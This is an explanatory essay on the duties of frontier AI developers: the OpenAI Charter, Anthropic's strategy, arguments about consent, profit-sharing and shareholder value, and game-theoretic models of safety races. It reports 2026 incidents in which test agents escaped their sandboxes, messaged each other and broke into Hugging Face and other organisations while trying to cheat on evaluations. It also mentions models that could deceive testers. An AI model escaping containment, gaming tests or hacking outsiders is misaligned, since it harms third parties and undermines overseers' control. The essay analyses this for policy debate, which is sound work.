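# What AI companies owe the public: preventing risks, sharing benefits, and the incentives for and against

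## AI companies and the two things asked of them

A small number of companies build the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. People ask them to prevent the harms their systems could cause, and to see that the gains reach people who neither own the companies nor buy from them. Most businesses are never asked to do the second. A shoe company has to sell shoes that don't fall apart and pay its taxes, but nobody expects it to plan how humanity will benefit from its work. People expect more of AI companies, partly because of what they are trying to build and partly because two of the biggest volunteered to do much of this when they started.

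### What a frontier developer does

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such a model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with a vast collection of text, computer code and images. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training software compares the prediction with the real fragment and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. This process repeats an enormous number of times on many thousands of specialized chips. The resulting model can continue almost any document but is a poor assistant, so the developer trains it further on examples of good answers, people's preferences between answers, and tasks with checkable results, such as programming problems.

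Staff, and sometimes outsiders, then test whether the model can do dangerous things, like helping someone break into a computer network, and add safeguards if it can. The developer can release the model by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting people use it through an app, or through an interface that other firms build into their software. It can instead publish the weights, after which anyone with enough hardware can run and alter the model, and the developer cannot take it back. Developers make money from subscriptions, usage fees and contracts with businesses and governments.

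An AI developer pays for chips and electricity long before customers pay for anything. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), concedes that "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" looks weird. A company in that position gives up income each month it holds back a finished model for more testing.

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, the four companies named in a consumer antitrust suit (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Most lists also include Meta. SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's AI company xAI, renamed after he merged it with his rocket firm SpaceX in 2026, according to JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises*. The best-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Several Chinese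 developers publish their models' weights.

### Harms to outsiders, and what "benefit" means

Misuse is the risk that someone uses a model to cause harm, for example by carrying out a cyberattack or building a biological weapon. Loss of control is the risk that a model acts in ways its developer did not intend and cannot promptly stop. Economic disruption is the risk that AI takes over paid work faster than workers and governments can adjust.

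Much of this damage would fall on outsiders. An externality is a cost or benefit to people who took no part in the decision that caused it. When a bar plays loud music until three in the morning, it earns money from the people dancing, but the family upstairs loses sleep and the bar pays nothing for it. Suppose the owner posts a sign promising to turn the music down at eleven. This is a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law requires and that carries no penalty of its own if broken. If the owner breaks it, the family can point to the sign or try to persuade the regulars to drink elsewhere, but it can't collect a fine.

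According to the campaign coalition Not For Private Gain (2026), in July 2026 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) got out of a closed environment in which OpenAI was testing its models. Around 700 of them took part in an attack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI, and stole internal credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. The harm occurred during testing, so companies that check their models only when they are about to release them are checking too late to prevent harm of this kind.

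Externalities can also be good. If AI helps to find a cure, people who never paid an AI company will live longer. But "benefit" can mean at least three things here, which are easily confused. One is the cure itself, which the technology helped produce. Another is access, such as whether a patient in a poor country can get the cure. A third is the profit from selling it, which goes to shareholders, wherever the patients live.

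OpenAI's record on access is strong. The Information (2026) reported in July that ChatGPT had close to a billion weekly users, but using ChatGPT does not give them a share of the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation received a 26 percent stake, then worth about $130 billion, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

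OpenAI's earlier *Planning for AGI and beyond* treats the fair distribution of benefits and fair access as separate questions. Altman's 2026 principles bring them much closer together. Under the heading "universal prosperity", he expects that people with cheap, easy-to-use AI will find new ways to create value, and he suggests that governments may need to consider "new economic models" so that everyone can take part. He may be right, but he is forecasting what access will do and makes no commitment about OpenAI's profits.

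### What OpenAI and Anthropic promised

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Under Delaware law, the Attorney General represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware News, 2025). In 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a one-page statement of the principles it would follow as it worked toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

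In its Charter, OpenAI committed to use any influence it gained over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It said its "primary fiduciary duty" was to humanity. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who must put another's interests ahead of their own. The promise to share benefits sounds sincere but is very loose, because the Charter doesn't specify a percentage, a date or a method.

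OpenAI went further on prevention. It was worried that the last stretch of AGI development would turn into a race with no time for safety precautions. So it promised, in what is known as the stop-and-assist clause, that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

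An example shows the likely reasoning behind this commitment. Suppose two companies are near AGI, one six months ahead of the other. The leader would like to spend a year on safety work but doesn't dare, because the follower would overtake it. If the follower drops out and lends the leader its researchers and chips, the leader can take the year. But the follower must first conclude that its rival is both ahead and trustworthy, just when it has the most to lose by doing so. The Charter names nobody else to make that judgement. The Charter also says that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", since advocacy alone would not be enough, and a company that believes this has a standing reason to stay in the race.

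By 2020, Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and other employees had left OpenAI to start a competitor, Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that they left over safety, commercialization and Altman's leadership style. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic's purpose was to help the world get AI's benefits while greatly reducing the risk, and to do so "for everyone in the industry" as well as for its own models. Under this plan, which he calls a "Race to the Top", Anthropic would develop safety methods that others could copy, and its example would attract talented people and push rivals to match it. Amodei wrote this account six years after the fact, in an essay arguing for legislation, and he may have made the story a little neater than it was.

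The two founding ideas are hard to reconcile. OpenAI promised to leave the race under certain conditions, while Amodei's strategy works best if Anthropic leads. Amodei admits there is a "real tension" in this strategy, because a leading company also speeds up the whole field. The benefits he lists are mostly advances in medicine, science, poverty reduction and quality of life. His account of Anthropic's founding includes no promise about who should receive the profits, so OpenAI promised more on that point, at least in words.

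In late 2022, Altman heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told OpenAI employees to fast-track a competing one, according to four people cited in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*. ChatGPT came out two weeks later. OpenAI broke no promise, since a chatbot was a long way from AGI, but the episode suggests that its instinct was to compete when a safety-minded rival seemed about to get ahead.

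OpenAI still publicly accepts both duties. Its *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) describes an "ongoing responsibility to maximize AI's benefits, broaden access, and manage risks". So the dispute is mostly over what that responsibility requires and who gets to check whether the company is meeting it.

### What became of the Charter

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI presented the stop-and-assist clause as one way it had arranged its own incentives. Another was a cap on what shareholders could earn, meant to remove the temptation to "capture value without bound". OpenAI dropped the cap in 2025, when it restructured its commercial arm as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

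The clause survived, but its legal force is unclear. Before agreeing not to object to the restructuring, the California Attorney General (2025) obtained a signed memorandum under which the new public benefit corporation (PBC) must publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Not For Private Gain takes this as a renewed commitment to stop and assist, and quotes a lawyer in the Delaware Attorney General's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". The coalition also points out that the clause isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the company legally. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the memorandum only requires the company to publish the Charter, and that the words about principles describe the document without obliging the company to follow it. Disputes under the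 memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, so a judge may have to choose between these readings.

Critics have paid more attention to the removal of the word "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) traces the mission through OpenAI's tax filings and finds that the 2024 version had shrunk to one sentence with no mention of safety. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) connects the removal with the move to a for-profit structure. The removal looks bad, but a tax form is weak evidence of a change in legal duty. The California memorandum keeps the mission as stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, regardless of what OpenAI writes on the form.

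Altman's *Our principles*, published on 26 April 2026, matters more. His five principles are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He mentions neither the Charter nor the clause, as Desmarais (2026) noted in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, which compares the two texts. Altman instead expects that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it proceeds further. This would be cooperation between companies that all stay in business. He also promises to be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he doesn't explain what happened to the clause, which was OpenAI's most distinctive principle.

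In June, OpenAI's (2026) policy agenda named the five new principles as its guide, while the Charter was still on the company's website. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use its first annual report on its mission to state whether it still holds to stop-and-assist and to describe any preparations for carrying it out.

The courts have not settled how far such founding promises are legally binding. Musk, a co-founder who put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, sued over what he called a betrayal of its nonprofit purpose. In May 2026 a jury found that he had filed too late, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

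By the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were instead proposing that AI labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI's statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, credits commercial competition with driving progress and helping to "prevent a concentration of power". Whereas the Charter called for OpenAI to respond to a dangerous race by dropping out and helping a competitor, the new proposal would let all the labs keep competing under common rules, which requires less of OpenAI and more of everyone else.

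### What might hold a company to its word

Employees and recruits can choose the more careful employer. Amodei reports that when a few candidates told a rival they had turned it down because of an Anthropic practice, the rival almost always took an interest in that practice. Customers can also leave. According to Desmarais, some ChatGPT users switched to Claude after OpenAI signed a contract with the US Department of War in February 2026. Journalists and critics can check a company's conduct against its published safety policy. Outside evaluators with access to a company's models and staff can find problems that its managers missed or would prefer not to disclose.

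Directors with a duty to a public mission can delay a product. *Not For Private Gain* notes that Zico Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's safety committee, testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. Regulators can compel disclosure and seek penalties. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. Rivals can agree to restrain themselves together, so that none loses by going first. That was the hope when Altman backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. A contract signed before the profits arrive, a tax, or a public shareholding could give the public some of the money without relying on the company's generosity.

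## The arguments that developers owe prevention and a share of the gains

The promises in OpenAI's Charter bind OpenAI at most, so if Google and Meta also owe the public something, the duty has to come from what they do. Most arguments for such a duty start with people who live with AI's dangers but had no part in creating them. Some real examples of such people emerged in 2026.

### Models that entered outside companies' systems

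In 2026, models from four developers got into the computer systems of unrelated organizations. Each incident happened during a test of the models' hacking skills, in which they were supposed to attack only practice targets.

The attack on Hugging Face in July was the best known. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were mostly trying to cheat on a test by finding the answers elsewhere. The company calls the incident a "warning shot" and says agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

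OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own past test runs, and within a day it had found three incidents, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At first it could reach only two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything. In August it found a fourth incident, from January.

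Meta confirmed a similar incident on 6 August (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). The test involved a fictional company that happened to share a real company's name. Gemini stopped once it had evidence that the targets were real. An outside testing firm, Irregular, was involved in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, and internet access was on when it should have been off.

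Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, grants that nobody was hurt in the OpenAI incident and that the economic damage was minimal. He still thinks a more capable group of agents with similar flaws could have caused a catastrophe, and he wants every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. Awkwardly, the companies harmed outsiders while running safety tests to find out how dangerous their models were, as their critics want them to do.

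### Risking other people's lives without asking

The argument from consent goes like this:

1. Developing frontier models puts people outside the company at risk of serious harm.
2. Those people never agreed to the risk.
3. Anyone who puts others at serious risk without their agreement must at least do what they reasonably can to reduce it.
4. So developers must do what they reasonably can to reduce the risk.

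The 2026 incidents show that outsiders can get hurt, but the evidence for harm on a very large scale is mostly expert opinion. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts to estimate the chance of catastrophe from 24 kinds of AI risk over five years, assuming that companies and governments carried on as usual. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the average estimate was 21.5 percent. "Catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which a single bad hurricane can cause. Saeri and colleagues also point out that the figures are averages of personal beliefs. But the argument for prevention would hold even if the chance were one percent.

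The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who asks to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström writes that Altman, unlike the driver, has asked "very few or perhaps none" of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking. Häggström concedes that a useful AI model is worth far more than five minutes, but many more lives may also be at risk.

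Nobody can get consent from eight billion people. If each person had a veto, nobody could carry out a large project, but without vetoes some people will face risks they rejected. Häggström accepts this and asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know something about it. He says this has not happened.

A company can't hold an election. Häggström thinks that in the meantime it should have to show, before deployment, that the risk is small. Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, proposes a similar rule against imposing significant risks on others without "overwhelming evidence of net benefit". This is stricter than the third premise, which requires only reasonable effort. A company could make every reasonable effort and still be left with a risk that nobody should take.

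The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2 percent chance of extinction in exchange for continued AI development, since AI might also save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If every new model carried a 2 percent risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98 to the 35th power, or about 49 percent, and AI companies together release 35 models in a short time. A developer that considers only its own next model will therefore underestimate the danger it is adding to.

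### They know the hazard best, and they hope to profit from it

Developers train the models, run the tests and keep the records, so they know more about the risks than anyone else and can do more to reduce them. If those best able to prevent a serious harm ought to prevent it, developers ought to prevent the serious harms their models could cause.

The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues considered users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks, and gave the most responsibility for addressing those risks to general-purpose AI developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The survey defined responsibility partly as being able to address a risk, so its results aren't independent support for the argument, but they do suggest that developers share the job with governments. *Unmitigated?* (2026) found no apparent relationship between the risks these experts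 held companies most responsible for and the risks that large companies acknowledge.

The Hugging Face incident is a good test of the claim that developers know most. A team at OpenAI noticed in late May that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have been able to. The managers who handled a related security problem in July didn't grasp what this meant. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Nobody outside OpenAI could have acted on those signals, and OpenAI didn't act on them in time. Katie Moussouris, who founded the security firm Luta Security, told Osmonbekov of being "taken aback by how long it took them" to detect such behavior. Developers have the best information but don't always look at it, so a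 duty based on their knowledge must also require them to examine that information.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, drew a different lesson. In comments quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), he argued that no company can make AI safe alone and behind closed doors. This view suits Delangue's business, which depends on people sharing their AI openly, but it is also fair. Developers know the most about their systems partly because they restrict outside access. If they gave more people access, others could share the work of preventing harm.

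It also seems fair that a company that profits from a risky activity should pay to make it safe. This applies even to companies that haven't made much profit, because they chose the risk in the hope of gain, while Hugging Face and the others didn't choose it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, reported in January that most companies focused only on building AI models were "hugely unprofitable". By September, Anthropic had managed two profitable quarters in a row, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. It would be absurd if Anthropic had acquired a duty to be careful at some point in 2026 while competitors still losing money were free to be reckless. The argument is much better at showing who should pay for prevention than how much they should pay, especially since customers benefit too.

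### Why "actively prevent" asks more than "do no harm"

A bar that keeps its music down avoids doing harm itself. If it also takes the car keys from a drunk customer, it is actively preventing harm that someone else would cause. For an AI developer, active prevention covers preventing misuse by other people, researching unsolved safety problems, and warning the public.

When someone misuses a model to commit a crime, the criminal is to blame, but the developer can be too. As Amodei argues, whether someone can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. If it publishes the weights, it gives up most of these controls, so it has to do nearly all of its prevention beforehand.

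Research matters because a company can apply every safeguard it knows of and still miss the problem. In July, Anthropic blamed its incidents mainly on the test setup, because it thought its models had honestly mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. In September, after a closer study, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and admitted that its earlier claims about what they believed had been too strong. Its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. A rule requiring companies to use the best available methods would not have helped, because those methods were inadequate.

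The timing of the disclosures shows why developers should warn the public. Anthropic started its search because OpenAI had gone public. If OpenAI had only apologized privately to Hugging Face, Anthropic might not have looked, and the organizations its models broke into might never have found out. Anthropic in turn urged other developers to review their own tests. Irregular says it notified the relevant companies in late July, yet Google confirmed its incidents only in mid-September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them, according to Sabin. Meta also confirmed its incident only after a press report. Google did contact the affected companies, as it owed them, but private notice doesn't warn other organizations that could be affected later.

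The arguments support a duty of reasonable care. A duty to prevent every possible harm would amount to a ban, because a developer can always run one more test. Courts may end up deciding what is reasonable when they rule on liability.

### Why the public might deserve a share

The arguments that AI companies in particular should share the gains are weaker than the arguments that they should prevent risks.

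One argument for sharing the gains is that the public helped to build the models. Developers trained them on text, code and pictures that millions of people made, and relied on decades of university research, much of it funded by taxpayers. If those who profit from other people's contributions owe them a return, developers owe the public a share. But the same reasoning applies to nearly every business. Novelists learn from library books and drug companies build on government-funded biology, and they mostly repay the public through ordinary taxes. AI differs because the models can compete with the people who supplied the training data. An illustrator may lose commissions to a model that learned from the illustrator's own pictures. That complaint is strong, but it supports paying illustrators rather than giving all of humanity a share.

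Displaced workers have a more direct claim. If a company gets rich by selling a machine that does people's jobs, and those people can't find other work, it seems the company should help them. Amodei has predicted that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Kahn notes that Amodei's forecasts have a mixed record. In early 2025 Amodei said AI would soon write up to 90 percent of code. This was largely true at Anthropic, but in most other businesses the figure was between 20 and 40 percent by January 2026.

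Suppose he is half right this time. Few people think the inventors of the refrigerator owed compensation to the men who cut ice from lakes, since everyone got cheaper cold food and the ice cutters could find other work. That comparison is less reassuring if AI can do the other work too. It is also unclear who should pay, because an employer that lays off staff saves their wages, while the developer gets only a fee. According to Kahn, Amodei thinks businesses should find new roles for staff, rich people should give, and governments should tax progressively, perhaps with a special tax on AI companies' profits. Dividing the duty this way, with the developer as one of several parties who owe something, seems about right.

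The argument from risk links sharing to prevention:

1. Everyone bears some of the risk from frontier AI.
2. The profits go to a small number of shareholders.
3. If some people bear a risk so that others can profit, the others owe them something.
4. So the shareholders owe something to everyone.

An investor who risks money on Anthropic gets shares in return. A farmer in Kenya could die in the same AI-assisted pandemic as the investor but gets no shares. The farmer may get cheap medical advice and, with luck, new medicines, which a defender of the companies could say outweigh the risk. They may, but nobody knows how large the risk is, so nobody can say that the farmer has been fully compensated. Sharing profits also can't make up for careless development, just as a taxi driver can't earn the right to jump an open drawbridge by handing each passenger $20.

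Others worry more about power than fairness. Very rich people and companies can fund campaigns, buy media outlets and hire the best lobbyists. If AI makes a few of them much richer than anyone has ever been, they may be able to escape democratic control. Spreading the wealth would help prevent that. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues ranked the centralization of power among the five most severe AI risks.

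Under this argument, it matters how the gains are shared. Kahn reports that Anthropic's cofounders have all committed to donating 80 percent of their wealth, and that its employees have pledged billions of dollars' worth of shares, which the company is matching. This is generous, but a founder who gives away $10 billion still decides who gets it. A tax or a public shareholding transfers that decision along with the money. A windfall clause, an advance promise to give away part of any extremely large profits, might or might not transfer that decision, depending on who controls the spending. None of these measures would take away the power that comes from running the models.

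### Friedman: whose money is it?

The economist Milton Friedman's answer to much of this, in *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), is that an executive works for the shareholders and should do what they want, which is generally to make as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". An executive who sacrifices profit for a good cause is "spending someone else's money for a general social interest". In effect, the executive is setting a tax and deciding how to spend it, with no voters involved. Friedman also doubts that someone who is good at running a company will know how to fight inflation or poverty.

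Friedman leaves more room for duties than people remember. He expects managers to follow ethical custom, which presumably forbids companies from endangering bystanders in secret. He also accepts that owners can choose a purpose other than profit, as the founders of a hospital do. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations, and their investors knew about the stated missions when they invested. A manager who spends money on safety there is arguably doing what the owners agreed to. Google and Meta are ordinary corporations, so their managers would need another justification for that spending.

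In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) agree with Friedman that managers should serve shareholders, but point out that shareholders care about more than money. Suppose a company can either release a model now, earning $100 million and causing $50 million of damage to outsiders, or test it for longer, earning $80 million and causing no damage. A manager who maximizes profit will release now, although testing would leave society $30 million better off.

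In Hart and Zingales's model, a shareholder votes for the clean option if

clean profit > dirty profit − λ × damage

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 for how much the shareholder cares about harm to others. Here that means 80 > 100 − 50λ, so anyone with a λ above 0.4 would vote for more testing.

Friedman would tell these shareholders to take the extra $20 million and repair the damage themselves. But the repair costs $50 million and may be impossible, since money can't make stolen data private again. Chicago Booth's *Where Friedman was wrong* explains that charity is different, because a dollar does the same good whether the company or the shareholder donates it. So Friedman's argument, which is strong against executives who give away profits, is weak against those who spend money to avoid causing damage.

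This reply has its own weakness, because it makes the company's duty depend on how kind its shareholders are. If they all had a λ of zero, the company would owe outsiders nothing beyond what law and custom require. The argument from consent doesn't have this problem, since the passengers have a right not to be driven off a bridge regardless of how the taxi company's owners feel about them.

### Nobody elected them

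People who probably agree with Friedman on little else now share his complaint about unelected managers. Karpf, a scholar of media and politics, believes that Amodei has a conscience but thinks AI companies shouldn't design the rules that will govern them. He writes that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revise them when they get in its way. He would prefer the government to enforce the rules and hold the industry liable for harm.

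Karpf is right that a company has no mandate to decide these things, but releasing a powerful model already makes a decision for the public, and skipping the safety tests doesn't make that decision more democratic. The lack of a mandate is a reason for outside rules, and for caution until they exist. Amodei accepts the principle, at least on paper, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "society must have a say in how this technology is used".

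Companies don't need an election to know that people don't want their computers hacked. The objection is stronger on questions where people reasonably disagree, such as who should get the money or how many job losses to accept for a faster cure. A chief executive's opinion on those questions deserves no more weight than anyone else's.

### Do innovators already give most of it away?

Some economists would say that companies share nearly all the gains from their innovations without trying. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2 percent of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers, largely through lower prices.

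His figure comes from two others. Innovators captured about 7 percent of the value at first, and those profits then shrank by about 20 percent a year as competitors caught up. If an invention saves the world $100 every year, the inventor gets $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and $4.48 in the third, for a total of $35 if the savings go on forever. Everyone else gets the rest of the $100 each year. If AI follows the same pattern, other people will gain roughly $44 billion for every $1 billion a developer makes in such profits.

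AI might well follow the pattern, because rival developers copy each other quickly and some publish their weights, which pushes prices down. But Nordhaus measured an average across the whole economy, which is a poor guide to an unusual industry. Frontier models cost so much to train that few companies can compete, and a developer whose AI helps to build its next AI might stay ahead for a long time. If the inventor's profits shrank by 5 percent a year instead of 20, they would total $140 instead of $35.

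Nordhaus's 2 percent estimate, if it holds, is a good reply to the argument that AI companies will keep all the gains, but not to every argument for sharing them. If AI were worth $20 trillion a year to the world, 2 percent would give the owners of a few companies $400 billion a year, which would still worry anyone concerned about concentrated power. The gains to consumers also may not reach the people who lost something. If a bank replaces its junior analysts with AI, it gets cheaper analysis and its customers may get cheaper loans, but the analysts are still out of work.

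### The case for not building it

Some critics think companies shouldn't be building these systems at all, however carefully they build them or fairly they share the gains. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of this view, argue for it in their 2025 book about superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Häggström is less absolute, but he puts the current risk of human extinction "well into the realm of double-digit percentages" and calls it unacceptable. He doesn't expect testing to fix this, because testers can't try every situation a model will encounter and a clever enough model could deceive them.

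Amodei replies that his critics picture AI development as rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He thinks developers can change the odds through how they train a model, how well they can see its internal workings, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. With the right choices, he says, the risks can be "very small". He adds that many others can build powerful AI, so if careful companies abstained, authoritarian states might build it first. He also argues that abstaining would lead to more deaths, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

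Anthropic's incidents offer some evidence for both sides. When Anthropic recreated the most troubling one in a simulation, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models did so roughly 30 percent of the time. So how a company builds a model probably does change the risk. But 30 percent is still far from "very small", even at a company whose founders wanted to show how to build AI safely.

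The point about other builders is harder to assess. If a hostile state would build the same thing a few months later, one company's restraint achieves little. But every developer can say this about the others, and it stays true as long as they all say it. A leading company also speeds up the whole field, so Amodei's strategy makes the world safer only if Anthropic improves other companies' safety enough to outweigh the harm of speeding them up, and nobody has measured either effect.

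He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but he doesn't say what evidence would convince him. He also runs a company that is preparing to sell shares to the public. Saunders warns that people who have spent years building something can't be trusted to think critically about its dangers, and he wants people without a conflict of interest to take part in such decisions.

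Neither side of this dispute gives developers an excuse for carelessness. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares should still want precautions at the companies that ignore their warnings, since those companies already have dangerous models and are training more. If Amodei is right, the companies are more answerable for what happens, because the odds of a bad outcome depend partly on what they do.

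## How competition rewards spending less on safety

Developers can be right that a rival would build a model if they didn't, though this is also a convenient excuse. If one company tests a model for three extra months and its competitor doesn't, the competitor has three months to win customers first, and the public still gets a less tested model. So each company has a reason to trim its safety work, and to trim it again once the others have. This can lead to a race to the bottom, in which rivals cut safety because the others might, until all are less safe than any of them wanted.

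Many industries reward speed without companies neglecting safety. Drug companies, for example, compete to be first to market but still test their drugs. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) suggests this is most likely because regulators, courts and customers penalize safety failures in established industries. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, thought these pressures were weaker for AI because buyers can't easily tell how safe a model is and much of the harm falls on third parties.

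### A race to build the first powerful AI

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the worry into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is a matter of luck and falls somewhere between 0 and a maximum called μ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is

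c − s

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. After that, only the winner's safety level counts. If the winner chose s = 0.7, its AI works 70 percent of the time and causes a disaster 30 percent of the time.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The teams don't care who wins when e = 0, while at e = 1 a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

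The maximum capability, μ, determines how much a team can gain by skipping precautions. Skipping all of them adds one point to a team's score, which rarely changes the winner if capabilities range from 0 to 10 but nearly always does if they range from 0 to 0.5. As μ approaches zero, the teams end up taking no precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose there are n teams and one of them lowers its safety by 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by 0.01/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it has made a disaster 0.01 more likely. The gain and the loss balance when

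s = μ / (e × n)

or at total safety, if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If there are only two teams and their enmity falls by half, both choose total safety and the risk disappears.

The other two cases have more complicated formulas. Setting μ to 2 gives these chances of disaster:

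| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

More teams and more hostility between them increase the risk, and so, less obviously, does knowing more about each other's capability. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can see how far behind the runner-up is, and it keeps only as much safety as that gap allows. With full enmity and a gap of 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.1. A team without this information can't tell when the race is close, so it has no reason to cut safety in response.

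One exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Adding teams then lowers the risk slightly, because only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

### Where the model fits badly

The model has one prize and one winner. Askell and colleagues point out that AI may instead be a perpetual race with no finish line, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead of one another. They would still have a reason to hurry, especially when they are close together, but no single release would decide the winner. Being first may not be worth much either, because a company that comes second can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If later companies do about as well as the first, most of the pressure to cut corners on safety goes away.

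The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster is also weak, because the developers whose models broke into outside systems in 2026 had not won the race.

The model overstates what safety work can achieve, because it assumes a team can always make its AI completely safe by accepting a lower score. Nobody knows how to do that for a very capable AI system. The model also overstates how much safety work holds a team back, because it assumes every precaution slows the team down, whereas in practice staff and customers sometimes reward care. Finally, it leaves out people outside the teams, so the teams worry about a disaster only because of what they would lose themselves.

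The biggest problem with Armstrong and colleagues' model is that each team chooses once and can't react to the others. They acknowledge that a fuller model could let the race unfold over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents such a model, in which two firms can speed up, slow down or pause whenever they like. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

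The two firms in this model care only about their own profits. Both race if the danger is low, but if it is high, the leader pauses at some point until safety knowledge or its rival catches up, because a disaster would end the firms' profits. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can last, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects from the other.

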